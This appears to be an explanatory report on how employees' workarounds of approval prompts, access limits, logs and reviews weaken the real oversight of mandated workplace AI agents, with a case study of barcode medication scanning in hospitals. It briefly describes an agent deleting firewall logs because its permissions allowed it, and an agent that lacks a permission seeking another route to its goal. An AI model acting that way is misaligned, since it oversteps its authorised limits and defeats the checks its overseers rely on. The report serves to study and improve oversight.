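# How workplace workarounds shape the real oversight of enterprise AI agents

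## Required agents, their safeguards, and what counts as a workaround

An enterprise AI agent is workplace software in which a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) not only writes answers but also chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files or sending messages. Some employers now require their staff to use these agents, and they add safeguards, which are technical or procedural checks meant to keep an agent's actions within what the organisation accepts. Most of these checks require an employee to do something, such as pick the right program, read a warning or review the finished work. But employees also have their own work to finish, and for decades researchers in information systems (the study of how organisations use computers) have observed people adapting required systems to fit that work. How well a safeguard protects an organisation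 therefore depends partly on what employees do when it gets in their way.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot answers a question with text, and an error in that text has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent gets a goal and tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to search a database or change an entry in it. The model picks a step, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop continues until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents similarly, as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. An agent may take ten more steps based on a mistake before anyone notices it.

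A product's name is a poor guide to what kind of software it is. A chatbot that can access an employee's email account and send messages from it is an agent for practical purposes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself how to reach the goal). An agent that can only read files has a small action-space, even if it plans freely.

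Many workplace agents act with the access rights of the person using them, so they can open and change whatever that person can. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. That limit is sensible, but it can still leave an agent with a lot of authority. A company may have let a clerk edit every customer record because it expected her to change only a dozen a day and to stop if something looked odd. An agent with the same right can use it a thousand times in a morning.

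### How an employer requires an agent

A mandate is an employer's requirement to use a tool. The simplest form is a rule, such as one requiring all corrections to customer records to go through the agent from March. An employer may also set a target, such as four in five staff using the agent every week, or ask each employee to show in a performance review how they have used it. It can also remove the alternative, such as the old editing screen.

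Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, use the related term "target IT" for the systems an organisation provides for work tasks. They note that employers often add policies on how they expect people to use those systems. A mandated agent is target IT that employees are under more pressure to use. The form of that pressure matters, because an employee can meet a usage target without getting any work done but can't get around the removal of the old screen that way.

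A mandate to use agents increases their use, while most safeguards slow each use or prohibit some uses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national security agencies from five countries wrote, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A usage target that covers every department applies regardless of how risky or sensitive the department's tasks are.

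### One task and its safeguards

In an invented example, Marta works in the accounts office of a company that sells heating parts. About 1,200 of the company's 40,000 customer records are wrong because customers have moved or someone has entered the same firm twice under different spellings. Her manager has told the office to use the company's agent for jobs like this. Marta gives it a list of returned mail and asks it to correct the records. It has to look up each customer, change addresses, merge duplicates and, where the evidence conflicts, email the customer to ask. A wrong address is easy to fix, but a merge that mixes two firms' order histories is hard to undo, and an email can't be recalled once it has reached a customer.

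The approved-tool list, which applies before Marta starts, names the AI products that staff may use for company work. Her company has put one agent on it. The agent may also have a list of the tools it can call; the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends an allow list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. The company can enforce the agent's list in software, but the approved-tool list works only if employees keep company work inside the products it names. That requires the approved agent to do the job tolerably well, or staff to put up with it when it doesn't.

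Access rights should follow the principle of least privilege, which means an account gets only the access its task requires. For this job, the agent needs to read and edit contact details and merge entries, but it does not need payment data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which a company lets an agent that installs software updates write almost anywhere. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Limits on access depend on employees working under their own accounts and requesting no more access than the job needs. Both habits are harder to keep up when employees must wait a week for access they lack.

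Before certain actions, the agent stops and shows Marta an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse the action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need a prompt, never the agent. Its examples include deleting critical records, and IMDA adds sending communications and making payments. Marta would therefore get prompts for merges and emails, but perhaps not for a change of address.

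Marta may also be able to grant a standing permission, which allows a whole class of actions in advance so that no prompt appears. Michael and Roesner describe the Claude chatbot as offering "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. The difference between a single approval and a standing one can be easy to miss. One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. In CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lapses at the end of the session, but approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) stays in force for that project or command. A prompt protects the customer records only if Marta reads it and can tell from it whether the merge is a good one. She must also be willing to refuse when 200 more prompts are waiting. By then, after a morning of prompts, approval fatigue may have set in, which is the decline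 in attention that follows many nearly always harmless prompts.

Each lookup, edit and email is logged, so someone can later reconstruct what the agent did. A usage dashboard may draw on the same data, but it shows how much each employee or team uses the agent. A security team can check it for odd patterns, and a manager can use it to see who is meeting the mandate. Logs cover only the work that passes through the approved agent, and they help only if each entry carries the right name and somebody reads them. Reading them can be hard because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns, agents' logs can be large, repetitive and loosely structured. The dashboard also depends on people using the agent because they have work for it, since a pointless job that Marta runs to raise her figure adds to the total just as a useful one does.

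Last, a person reviews the result. That could be Marta, or a colleague who compares a sample of the corrected records with the returned mail. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, lets an agent close low-risk IT requests such as password resets without an engineer, and has a reviewer audit a sample of them every two weeks. This kind of review suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as Marta's address changes, but it would come too late to stop a mistaken email.

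Review depends on the reviewer having time, checking the records against something other than the agent's own account, and recognizing that a tidy record might be wrong. An employer that brought in the agent to save hours may have assigned those hours to other work. IMDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has performed reliably so far.

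### What researchers mean by a workaround

Suppose Marta's account doesn't have permission to merge records, and the IT department needs nine days to grant it. Her colleague Tom, who has permission, gives her his password, and she finishes the merges by lunch. Most people would call this a workaround, but researchers have disagreed about the limits of the term.

*Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 information systems papers that either defined "workaround" or gave an example of one. It sorted the definitions into five groups. One covered any deviation from set procedures, which would include mistakes, and another covered any action that follows from resistance, which would include sabotage. The papers agreed more on the behaviour they called workarounds than on the definition. In that behaviour, a block keeps someone from finishing a job satisfactorily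 on the designed path, which is how the rules and the software lay the job out. The person then deliberately takes another route to the same goal and leaves the block at least partly in place. Using Tom's password fits this description because the company wanted the duplicates merged, a missing right prevented it, and Marta's account still lacked that right the next morning.

A workaround is a departure from the intended use of a system or procedure that someone makes to get past an obstacle to a work goal. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk point out that some obstacles are intentional, like the time-consuming steps in hospital medication systems that exist to reduce errors. An approval prompt is also an intentional obstacle, since it protects the records by delaying the work.

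The reviewers sort workarounds into three groups. People may use the required system in a way it wasn't designed for, as Marta does with Tom's password. They may bypass it, as Marta would if she corrected the records in another program. Or they may use it as intended but keep something else alongside it, such as a private spreadsheet of the records Marta doesn't trust the agent with.

Some neighbouring behaviour falls outside the term:

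- If Marta pastes the wrong column into her instructions and the agent overwrites delivery addresses with billing addresses, she has made an error. She intended no departure from anything.
- If she tells the agent to scramble the records so that the project fails, that is sabotage, because she no longer shares the goal.
- If she tells her manager that she won't let an agent touch customer data, and leaves the records alone until he decides, she is openly refusing. She has taken no other route to the goal. Had she quietly corrected the records by hand, it would have been a bypass.
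- If she uses a setting that the company offers to make the agent write addresses in the house style, she is customising it with permission and has never left the designed path.

A manager's approval alone does not turn a workaround into customisation. If Marta's manager knows about the password and tells her to carry on until IT catches up, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk would still call it a workaround, since nobody has removed the block. "Always allow" is harder to classify because it depends on the employer's policy. Clicking it is customisation if the employer has left that choice to staff, but if the policy expects a person to consider every merge, it is a workaround, even though the software maker supplied the button.

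If Marta uses the agent only to improve her number on the dashboard, the narrow definition doesn't count this as a workaround, because her goal differs from that of the designed path, which was to correct records. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) uses a broader definition that covers personal goals and includes pretending to comply. The broader definition is more useful for judging a safeguard, because the company loses reliable information whatever the behaviour is called. *Workarounds in Information Systems Research* (Ejnefjäll, Ågerfalk and Hedrén, 2023) added 31 newer papers to the review and found that researchers still apply the word to different things.

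Shadow IT and workarounds overlap but are not the same. Haag and Eckhardt define shadow IT as hardware, software or services that people build, introduce or use for their jobs without the organisation's explicit approval, or even its knowledge. An employee's own phone is not shadow IT if company policy allows it. Shadow IT is also not always a workaround. Someone may join the team's unapproved WhatsApp group because colleagues press her to, even though nothing is obstructing her work. Haag and Eckhardt's definition includes shadow IT that people use openly, while a literature review by Klotz, Kopper and colleagues reserves the term for covert use. An unapproved AI system is usually called shadow AI, and if it can also act, it is an unapproved agent. For example, if Tom paid for an agent himself and connected it to the customer database under his own login, it would be an unapproved agent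 with all of his access rights.

### Oversight as written and effective oversight

Under her company's policy, Marta approves every merge and a colleague reviews the corrected records, so anyone reading it would expect very few bad merges to survive. Effective oversight is the share of harmful actions that people and safeguards catch in practice. Alter makes a similar distinction for organisational routines in general, between what should happen and what actually happens.

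Suppose the agent proposes 300 merges, 20 of which would wrongly join two different firms. Marta clicks through them quickly and rejects five of the 20. Her colleague checks a sample and finds three of the remaining 15. Together they have caught eight of 20, or 40 per cent. If Tom's unapproved agent makes two more bad merges that nobody reviews, the share caught falls to eight of 22, about 36 per cent, even though the approved agent's log stays the same.

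The company cannot easily see this figure. It has a record of the eight catches, but the 14 misses look like ordinary customer records until a customer complains. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very quick responses may mean rubber-stamping. These are useful signs, but Marta would also reject few merges if the agent did them well.

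A workaround can also raise the share. Suppose Marta had broken a rule against copying customer data by saving the original records to a spreadsheet before the agent began. She compares the two versions afterwards, finds six more bad merges and has them undone, which brings the total to 14 of 22. The company's records are now cleaner, but there is an unprotected file of customer data on her desktop.

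## Why people work around systems they are required to use

Early researchers studied why people start using new workplace software, and most of the people they studied were free to ignore it. Employees who are required to use a program have less freedom, but they still have some. Later researchers studied how employees use that freedom: how they respond to obstacles, how long they put up with security rules, and what they pick up from colleagues.

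### What a mandate changes

The technology acceptance model (TAM), which Fred Davis published in 1989, traces a person's use of a program to two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much she thinks the program will help with her job, and perceived ease of use is how little effort she expects it to take. These beliefs shape her intention to use the program, which leads to use. If Marta thinks the agent will get through the returned mail faster than she can and will be easy to instruct, she will probably use it.

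In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined TAM and seven other models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (Wolfe, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes its four main parts. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy correspond roughly to TAM's two beliefs. Social influence is whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system, and facilitating conditions are the training and technical support she can get. The first three affect her intention to use the system, while facilitating conditions mainly affect use itself. In the original tests, UTAUT explained up to 70 per cent of the variance in intention, or how much people differed in how strongly they meant to use a system. That is high for a model of behaviour, but the figure covers what people intended to do, not what they did.

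UTAUT also considers whether use is voluntary. Pressure from managers and colleagues has a significant effect on people's intention to use a system when their employer requires it, but little effect when use is optional. Even when use is required, the effect fades as users gain experience. Marta may intend to use the agent because her manager expects it, even if she thinks it does the job badly.

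Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, tested models of technology acceptance in a field study in banking, where staff had to use the system. The relationships in the models differed from those found in voluntary settings. One reason to expect a difference is that people use a mandatory system whether or not they like it. Suppose 60 of 100 clerks like a new system and 40 don't. If use is optional, perhaps 55 of the 60 and ten of the 40 will use it, so a clerk's opinion is a good guide to whether she uses it. If the employer switches off the old system, all 100 use the new one, and opinion no longer predicts use. The 40 clerks still dislike the system, but the number of users doesn't show it. *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, a literature review, likewise warns that usage under a mandate may not reflect how people feel about a system.

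Engelbert and Graeml (2014), in *IT acceptance*, cite the researchers William DeLone and Ephraim McLean, who hold that no system use is totally mandatory. People who have to use a program usually still decide which jobs to do in it and how carefully. An AI agent leaves its user even more to decide. Marta chooses what to hand over, how much to explain and whether to read each approval prompt. A count of her sessions would not show any of these choices.

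People at different levels of a company may also differ in how much they use AI before it is required. Wolfe and colleagues surveyed 2,257 staff at a multinational consulting firm, of whom 1,256 used AI. Senior employees were more likely to use it, while years of experience and region made no difference. If other firms are similar, the managers who write a mandate will often be users already, and they may underestimate how demanding it is for everyone else.

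### From obstacle to workaround

Acceptance models cover little of what happens after someone starts using a system. Alter built his theory to explain that period, drawing on about 300 articles that mention workarounds in hospitals, factories, call centres and government offices. It is a process theory, meaning it sets out a sequence of steps and the factors that affect each one. Marta's lack of permission to merge records can illustrate both.

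The sequence begins with what each party wants, before anyone meets an obstacle. Marta's manager wants clean records and heavy use of the agent, the IT department wants only authorised people to merge records, and Marta wants to finish the returned mail. Alter points out that managers and designers may communicate badly, so the resulting system may not match what either intended.

These intentions help produce a structure, which includes the software, its rules, performance goals, monitoring and rewards. In Marta's office, the goal is 1,200 corrected records by the end of the month. The log lists each merge under the name of whoever is logged in, and the dashboard rewards use of the agent. Some parts of the structure were never planned. The nine-day wait for permissions, for instance, grew as requests piled up.

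Next, the person believes they need a workaround. Marta has a deadline and 300 duplicates that she doesn't have permission to merge. A colleague who also lacked permission but had no deadline might wait. Marta could also be wrong about needing a workaround, since the permission might have come through that morning without her noticing.

She then thinks of possible workarounds and weighs their benefits, drawbacks and risks. She could ask Tom to do the merges, but he is busy. She could borrow his password. Or she could have the agent copy the order history from one record into the other and blank the duplicate, which has much the same effect as a merge but needs only editing rights. The options she considers depend on what she knows, including that Tom has permission to merge records. They also depend on her chance of being caught, which is low if the log will show Tom's name, and on whether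 she thinks password sharing is wrong.

An agent could make this step easier, because Marta can ask it for another way to get the job done. One of the open questions Alter listed in 2014 was when software might be able to design and perform workarounds by itself. An agent that lacks a permission and looks for another way to reach its goal is doing something close to that.

Marta now chooses one of the options, or none. For this step, Alter borrows from psychology's theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intentions depend on her attitude to an act, what she thinks others expect and whether she believes she can do it. Marta sees no harm in using the password, everyone in the office shares theirs, and typing it in is easy. This workaround takes her a minute, but one that requires someone to write software can take months.

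Marta sees the benefit straight away, because she finishes the merges by lunch, but she may never see the wider consequences. The log now shows that Tom approved 300 merges, so if one of them mixes up two firms, the reviewer will question the wrong person. If Tom's account can open payment data, the agent could open it all morning too. The IT department also never learns what problems its nine-day wait caused.

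Alter acknowledges that the sequence reflects a rationalist view, in which people notice an obstacle and decide what to do about it. Someone in a hurry may do several steps at once or skip the weighing. He also revised the theory repeatedly to fit the examples he had found, so their fit is weak evidence for it. A more serious problem is that his search found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never tried. Without those, it is hard to tell which factors determine whether a workaround happens. The theory helps identify possible causes but doesn't show how much each one matters.

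### A required system that staff avoided and then reinvented

Marie-Claude Boudreau and Daniel Robey studied how staff at a large government agency responded to a new system they were required to use (*Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, 2005). It was an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a suite of linked programs that runs functions such as purchasing and accounting. ERP systems often force people to complete steps in a fixed order, and managers tend to expect this to standardise the work. The agency's staff at first avoided the system as much as they could. Later they used it, but worked around its constraints in ways its designers had not intended. Boudreau and Robey call the first response inertia and the second reinvention.

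In Alter's retelling, many employees went to few or no training sessions when training was voluntary. Many also kept filling in paper forms and left the data entry to "power users", colleagues who knew the system well. In one later reinvention, a user who believed the system had nowhere to record a credit card payment put it in a field meant for a statistical code. Alter treats this as a case where the user may have only imagined the gap.

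Boudreau and Robey attribute the shift from avoidance to reinvention to what they call improvised learning, prompted by project leaders, power users and peers. This fits UTAUT, in which social influence matters most when use is mandatory. But colleagues who persuade someone to use a system can also pass on their own workarounds, so the same influence may increase both use and workarounds.

The change could easily look like success to a manager who sees only usage figures. Avoidance is visible because few staff appear in the system's records. Once staff have reinvented the system, nearly all of them appear, but some fields contain information that doesn't match their labels. An employer that checks for workarounds only in the first few months could miss this second stage. The study explains how the change happened at a single agency, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

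### The compliance budget

Following security rules takes effort that usually doesn't help employees finish their own work. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and those they expected for the organisation. The paper compares an employee's willingness to comply to a budget. Each rule uses up some of it, and once the drawbacks outweigh the benefits the employee can see, she starts looking for ways around further demands. The paper recommends that companies manage this budget as they would a financial one, because employees' willingness to comply can limit how well any security measure works.

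*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same research, adds that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the burden someone else could measure, and that the perceived burden builds up from task to task. A two-second interruption can therefore feel burdensome if it is the fortieth that morning.

Suppose Marta is willing to spend 15 minutes a day on security. Logging in with codes from her phone takes five minutes and encrypting attachments takes another five, which leaves five for approval prompts, enough to read 50 at six seconds each. If the agent shows her 200, reading them all would take 20 minutes. She can stop reading most of them or save time elsewhere, perhaps by not encrypting attachments. A new safeguard can therefore weaken an old one run by a different department.

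Alter's theory follows one workaround at a time. The compliance budget extends it mainly by considering the combined effort of all the rules a person has to follow, which can explain why someone drops a rule she has followed for years. But people's actual limits can't simply be measured in minutes, and 17 interviews can't establish where a person's limit lies or how much it varies. The reasoning also becomes circular if the only sign that someone has run out of budget is that she has stopped complying. A fair test would have to vary the number of demands and check whether compliance with each one falls as the number rises.

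A larger set of interviews supports the basic idea. In *Comply or die is dead* (2013), Iacovos Kirlappos, Adam Beautement and Angela Sasse analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for not complying with security rules, and found that these centred on a perceived conflict between security and productive work. People may prefer to tell an interviewer that they were busy rather than careless. Still, the answers suggest that reminding employees that security matters will do little if following the rules takes just as much time away from their work.

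Compliance can also erode without any new demands. *The Role of Learning and Risk Perception in Compliance* (Gonzalez and Sawicka, 2003) describes this erosion as common in both safety and security systems and treats feedback as central to it. Feedback could mislead someone like Marta into thinking that she doesn't need to read the prompts. In the earlier example, 280 of the agent's 300 proposed merges were correct, so approving one without reading it would turn out well about 93 times in 100. She would save a few seconds each time, while the bad merges might not come to light for weeks.

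### How workarounds spread

A workaround can change the work of people who didn't choose it. Wolf and Beverungen (2019) studied this in *Conceptualizing the Impact of Workarounds* through 24 interviews at a healthcare provider, a consulting firm, a small IT company and a media group. They focused on handoffs, where work passes from one person to another. In some offices, employees work separately and contribute to a shared result. In others, one person's output is the next person's input, or work goes back and forth between them. The more two people's tasks depend on each other, the harder it is for either to change their routine alone.

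Suppose Marta has the agent add "XX" to the surname of every customer whose address is uncertain, because the database has no field for recording that. The clerk who prints delivery labels now has to delete the letters, whether or not he knows why they are there. If he sends the cleaned names back to the database, Marta has to find another way to track the uncertain addresses. Wolf and Beverungen call their data preliminary, and half the interviews came from the consulting firm, but one person's workaround can create work for another wherever they share a record.

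Colleagues also copy each other's workarounds on purpose. In *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations*, Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen (2020) traced nine workarounds in three organisations to three kinds of misfit. A technology misfit means the software or process isn't good enough for the work. An organisational misfit is a gap between the process on paper and how people carry it out. A strategic misfit means the technology doesn't fit the organisation's strategy or government policy. Once one employee had found a workaround, it could spread to co-workers who saw it or heard about it. With suitable governance, a workaround could become official practice or lead to a redesign that removed the misfit, but some changes spread without managers noticing or directing them.

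In *Emergence and Consequences of Drift in Organizational Information Systems*, Singh (2010) uses "drift" to mean local changes to an organisation's systems that nobody at the centre intended. These include workarounds of mandated applications, which Singh attributes mainly to a poor fit between the required technology and its task. Singh also warns that drift can be costly.

According to Alter, people can improvise a workaround in seconds or minutes. If it works, they may repeat it until it becomes routine over days or weeks, and over months or years it can lead to a formal change. It can also stay in use long after the original problem has gone. In one factory he cites, engineers set up a temporary manual procedure because a new grinding machine had integration problems. The operators came to depend on the procedure and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never fully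 used the machine's capabilities. In another case, medical interns passed a list of workarounds on to the next group.

An agent's workarounds may be easier to pass on, because they can be saved in an instruction or a settings file. A new employee who watches Marta type in Tom's password can see that something is irregular, but one who copies a settings file that approves all merges in advance may never learn that the company wanted a person to consider each one.

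### Hazard or repair

Researchers disagree about whether workarounds mainly keep poorly designed systems usable or mainly break rules that protect people. Alter's review contains good evidence for both views.

In the nursing homes in one study, the ordering software blocked excessive drug doses. Staff got around the block by entering several smaller doses of the same drug instead of discussing the order with a doctor or pharmacist, as they should have. At an AT&T switching station that served New York's airports, warnings about the use of battery power had been disabled because of false alarms. When a manageable power failure occurred, the missing warnings were one of several reasons it escalated and grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. Nurses who carry spare patient barcodes to save themselves a walk also weaken a check that they are giving the right drug to the right patient.

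Each of these workarounds let someone keep working but removed a protection that would matter only when something went wrong. Alter observes that workarounds are more likely to create new problems when the people who design them don't understand why the existing routine is there. Workarounds can also hide a fault from the people who could fix it. If everyone silences a false alarm, whoever maintains the alarm has no reason to repair it.

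But sometimes using a system as designed would produce wrong results or prevent people from doing their work. Engineering analysts in a 1986 study knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they had to enter the pipes as cold to get correct results. In another study, a purchasing system could not issue an order for zero dollars, so staff recorded free items as costing five dollars. This made the accounts slightly wrong but let them place the order. Some researchers Alter cites regard such adjustments as a normal part of making general-purpose software work in a particular office.

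*Making AI Work* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) defends this view with a case from a university. It is an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher analyses their own experience, here using field notes and old emails. The researcher wanted to let non-technical staff ask questions about a staff development fund through Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The fund's transaction log was on course to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than Copilot could take in at once. The researcher therefore wrote a Python program that joined the raw data and summarised it in short reports that a custom version of Copilot could use.

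Much of the work was political. The researcher tried to ease colleagues' unspoken fears of losing their jobs. A manager publicly questioned the researcher's job title, and a senior leader required the initiative to cost nothing and go through central approval. The researcher eventually took the project to academics in other faculties and a university-wide research centre. Lee and colleagues argue that organisations should treat such effort as part of making AI work, not as a deviation, because developers release general-purpose AI models unfinished and somebody has to fit them to the job.

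The technical part of the argument is convincing. The log was too large for Copilot, and following the rules would not have changed that. Summarising a large table before giving it to a language model is also a recognised technique. The political part is harder to judge from one side's account. On an earlier project, the same manager had suggested linking the researcher's solution to a centrally managed system. The researcher took this as an attempt to bury the solution in bureaucracy, but the manager might have described it as ordinary care for the university's data.

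Lee and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks to the solution. Because the researcher developed it privately, it became shadow IT that duplicated some official data and functions. It also hid the official tool's limits and the labour that had gone into making up for them. The repair was necessary, but it created a new risk, because anyone who asked Copilot about the fund would depend on the script's summaries. If the script left out a category of spending, the answers could be wrong without looking wrong. Lee and colleagues note that findings from this single case do not generalise statistically.

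Some researchers have tried to settle the dispute by sorting workarounds into types. Wolf and Beverungen describe an earlier scheme with three types. People use "hindrance" workarounds to avoid a system they find cumbersome or unimportant. "Harmless" workarounds use a system in an unintended way with little effect on the work, and "essential" ones depart from the prescribed process and strongly affect the outcome. The scheme is hard to apply in advance because the person choosing a workaround may be unable to see its effects, and disabling a false alarm, for example, probably seemed harmless at the time.

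Workarounds are better judged by what the obstacle was for and whether the workaround still serves that purpose. A limit on how much data Copilot can read protects nobody at the university, so a script that gets around it removes no safeguard, although the script needs checks of its own. A block on excessive doses is meant to make someone stop and think, and entering the dose in parts defeats that purpose. Approval prompts for merges are more like the dose block. But if a company's agent asks for approval of every trivial edit, many of its prompts protect very little. Employees who skip those may be making a reasonable choice, though they may also learn to skip the important ones.

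### What this predicts for agents

Nobody developed these theories for software that acts on its own, but they lead to predictions that evidence about agents can test.

If the acceptance research applies to agents, a mandate will increase their use even among employees who find them unhelpful, and pressure from managers and peers will matter most in the early months. Usage figures should then be a poor measure of how much useful work the agents do. It would count against this prediction if teams pushed to use agents more also completed correspondingly more useful work.

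Alter's theory predicts more workarounds when an obstacle blocks an important goal, another route is easy to find and detection is unlikely. Removing the obstacle should therefore reduce them. That prediction would be wrong if employees kept sharing passwords just as often once they could get permissions within an hour. Tighter monitoring alone may only change the form workarounds take. One study in Alter's review found that people under strict reporting demands entered invalid data in forms to gain time. The government agency's experience also suggests that workarounds change over time, from openly avoiding a system to using it in unintended ways that are harder to see.

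The compliance budget implies that employees will give each approval prompt less attention as prompts and demands from other safeguards add up. Cutting harmless prompts should then improve attention to the rest. The idea would be of little use here if people examined the two-hundredth prompt as carefully as the tenth, or if fewer prompts made no difference.

Research on how workarounds spread predicts that employees who sit together, share files or pass work to each other will have similar standing permissions and unofficial tools, even when their tasks differ. If these choices depended on each person's task or temperament rather than their contacts, copying between colleagues would be a weak explanation for them.

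The views of workarounds as hazards and as repairs predict different results from blocking them. If workarounds are mostly hazards, blocking them should increase the share of harmful actions that a company catches, with little loss of useful work. If they are mostly repairs, blocking them should slow the work, lower its quality or push employees towards tools that the company can't see. Which view is right may depend on the safeguard. A study can't settle the question by counting only broken rules, because both views predict that people will break them.

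## What workarounds did to a safety check: barcode scanning in hospitals

For more than two decades, hospitals have required nurses to use barcode medication administration, a computer system meant mainly to catch mistakes. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the computer compares both with the doctor's order. Researchers have followed nurses on their rounds and counted how often the nurses work around the scanner, and some have also counted medication errors. This makes scanning the best-measured precedent for the safeguards around AI agents.

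### How scanning should catch a mistake

The system covers the last step before a drug reaches a patient, when usually nobody is left to notice an error. The nurse logs in, fetches the drug and reads its label against the patient's electronic medication record. She scans the drug and the wristband, gives the drug and records that she gave it. If the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match the order, the computer shows or sounds an alert. She can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason.

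*Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (Lichtner and Dowding, 2022) sets out what else has to happen for a scan to work as a check. The nurse has to confirm that the wristband belongs to the right person, for example by asking for a name and date of birth. The wristband scan has to open that person's record, and the drug scan has to match an order in it. She has to do all this before giving the drug, deal with one patient at a time and pay attention to any alert. Even then, the computer treats the order as correct. If a doctor enters a prescription in the wrong patient's record, every scan will match, and only a nurse who knows the patient is likely to question it.

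### Fifteen workarounds and their causes

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) give the most detailed catalogue of nurses' workarounds in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006, using five methods because staff may not volunteer that they break rules about drugs. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff and managers, and sat in on meetings about the system. They also took part in one hospital's failure analysis, in which a team lists the ways a process can go wrong, and examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals.

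The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Seven skip a step, such as scanning the patient. One reverses the order of steps: a nurse records a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven change or add a step, such as muting the alarm so it doesn't disturb patients.

Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, carts that didn't fit through doorways, and wristbands that patients had chewed. Pharmacies sent a 10-milligram tablet for a 20-milligram order, so the nurse had to record a partial dose and order the rest. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Technology and the organisation of the work each contributed to all 15 types of workaround, none of which was malicious. Much of this equipment is now old, but *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes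 to maintain patient safety* (2024), a study of children's wards, describes similar trouble with wristband printers, borrowed laptops and labels that liquid medicines had made unreadable.

In the December 2005 logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of 307,698 drug administrations and 4.2 per cent of 142,203 patient identifications. For 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides with a usable reason, the nurse reported only that the scan had failed. Only three overrides had a reason along the lines of scanning being unnecessary. Nurses may prefer to blame the scanner, and a menu of standard reasons makes that easy.

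These percentages do not measure how common workarounds were, as Koppel and colleagues warn. An override can be a sensible response to a torn label, and the logs leave out every workaround that ends in a normal scan.

### A scan without a check

Nurses in the study printed spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore them on belt rings and sleeves. Suppose a nurse has the barcode for the patient in bed four on her belt. She scans it and that patient's heart drug, gets a match, and then walks to bed five by mistake. The computer has checked the drug against the right order, but it hasn't checked who takes the drug. The log entry looks the same as one from a scan of the patient's wristband.

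The check can fail in a similar way when nurses scan the drug. If a dose consists of four 50-milligram tablets in separate packages, the nurse should scan all four. Some nurses scanned one package four times, which is quicker and gives the same record. If one of the other packages holds a different strength, or a different drug that looks similar, the computer cannot detect it. *Barcoding Better? Not So Fast* (2021), a newsletter from Patient Safety Solutions, describes a nurse who found a smudged drug label and copied the label from the hospital's ordering system instead. The computer was then comparing the order with itself, so it was bound to find a match.

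A nurse can create a false record without a workaround, just by following hospital procedure. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) summarises the procedures of four Dutch hospitals. At one of them, if a patient was asleep or away, the nurse was supposed to leave the drug at the bedside, register it as given and check at two in the morning. The record could therefore show a dose that nobody had taken.

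Lichtner and Dowding distinguish workarounds that nullify the check from those that leave it intact. A nurse who scans a loose wristband after asking the patient's name and comparing it with the band has broken the procedure but still made the check. The same distinction applies to overrides. An auditor who reads only the log would question a nurse who overrode a damaged barcode after carefully reading the label, but not one who scanned a barcode on a doorjamb without looking up.

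### Whether workarounds lead to errors

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could cause but did not count any. The Dutch researchers van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues did so in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). Between 2014 and 2016, three trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses in four of the eight Dutch hospitals that had scanning when the study began. The nurses knew the students were watching them but not exactly what the students were recording. The students recorded 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients, and the researchers compared these records with the prescriptions and each ward's procedures.

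Nurses used a workaround in 66 per cent of administrations. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly lower figure of 62.7 per cent for the same data. The researchers had assumed 8 per cent when they calculated how many observations they would need. Procedural workarounds, such as scanning nothing, were the most common, at 36 per cent of the total. In another 28 per cent, the nurse didn't scan the patient, usually because there was no wristband.

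Administrations were more likely to contain an error when the nurse had used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The odds of an error, meaning the number of administrations with an error divided by the number without one, were about three times as high. If 10 in every 100 administrations without a workaround contained an error, for example, about 25 in 100 with a workaround would.

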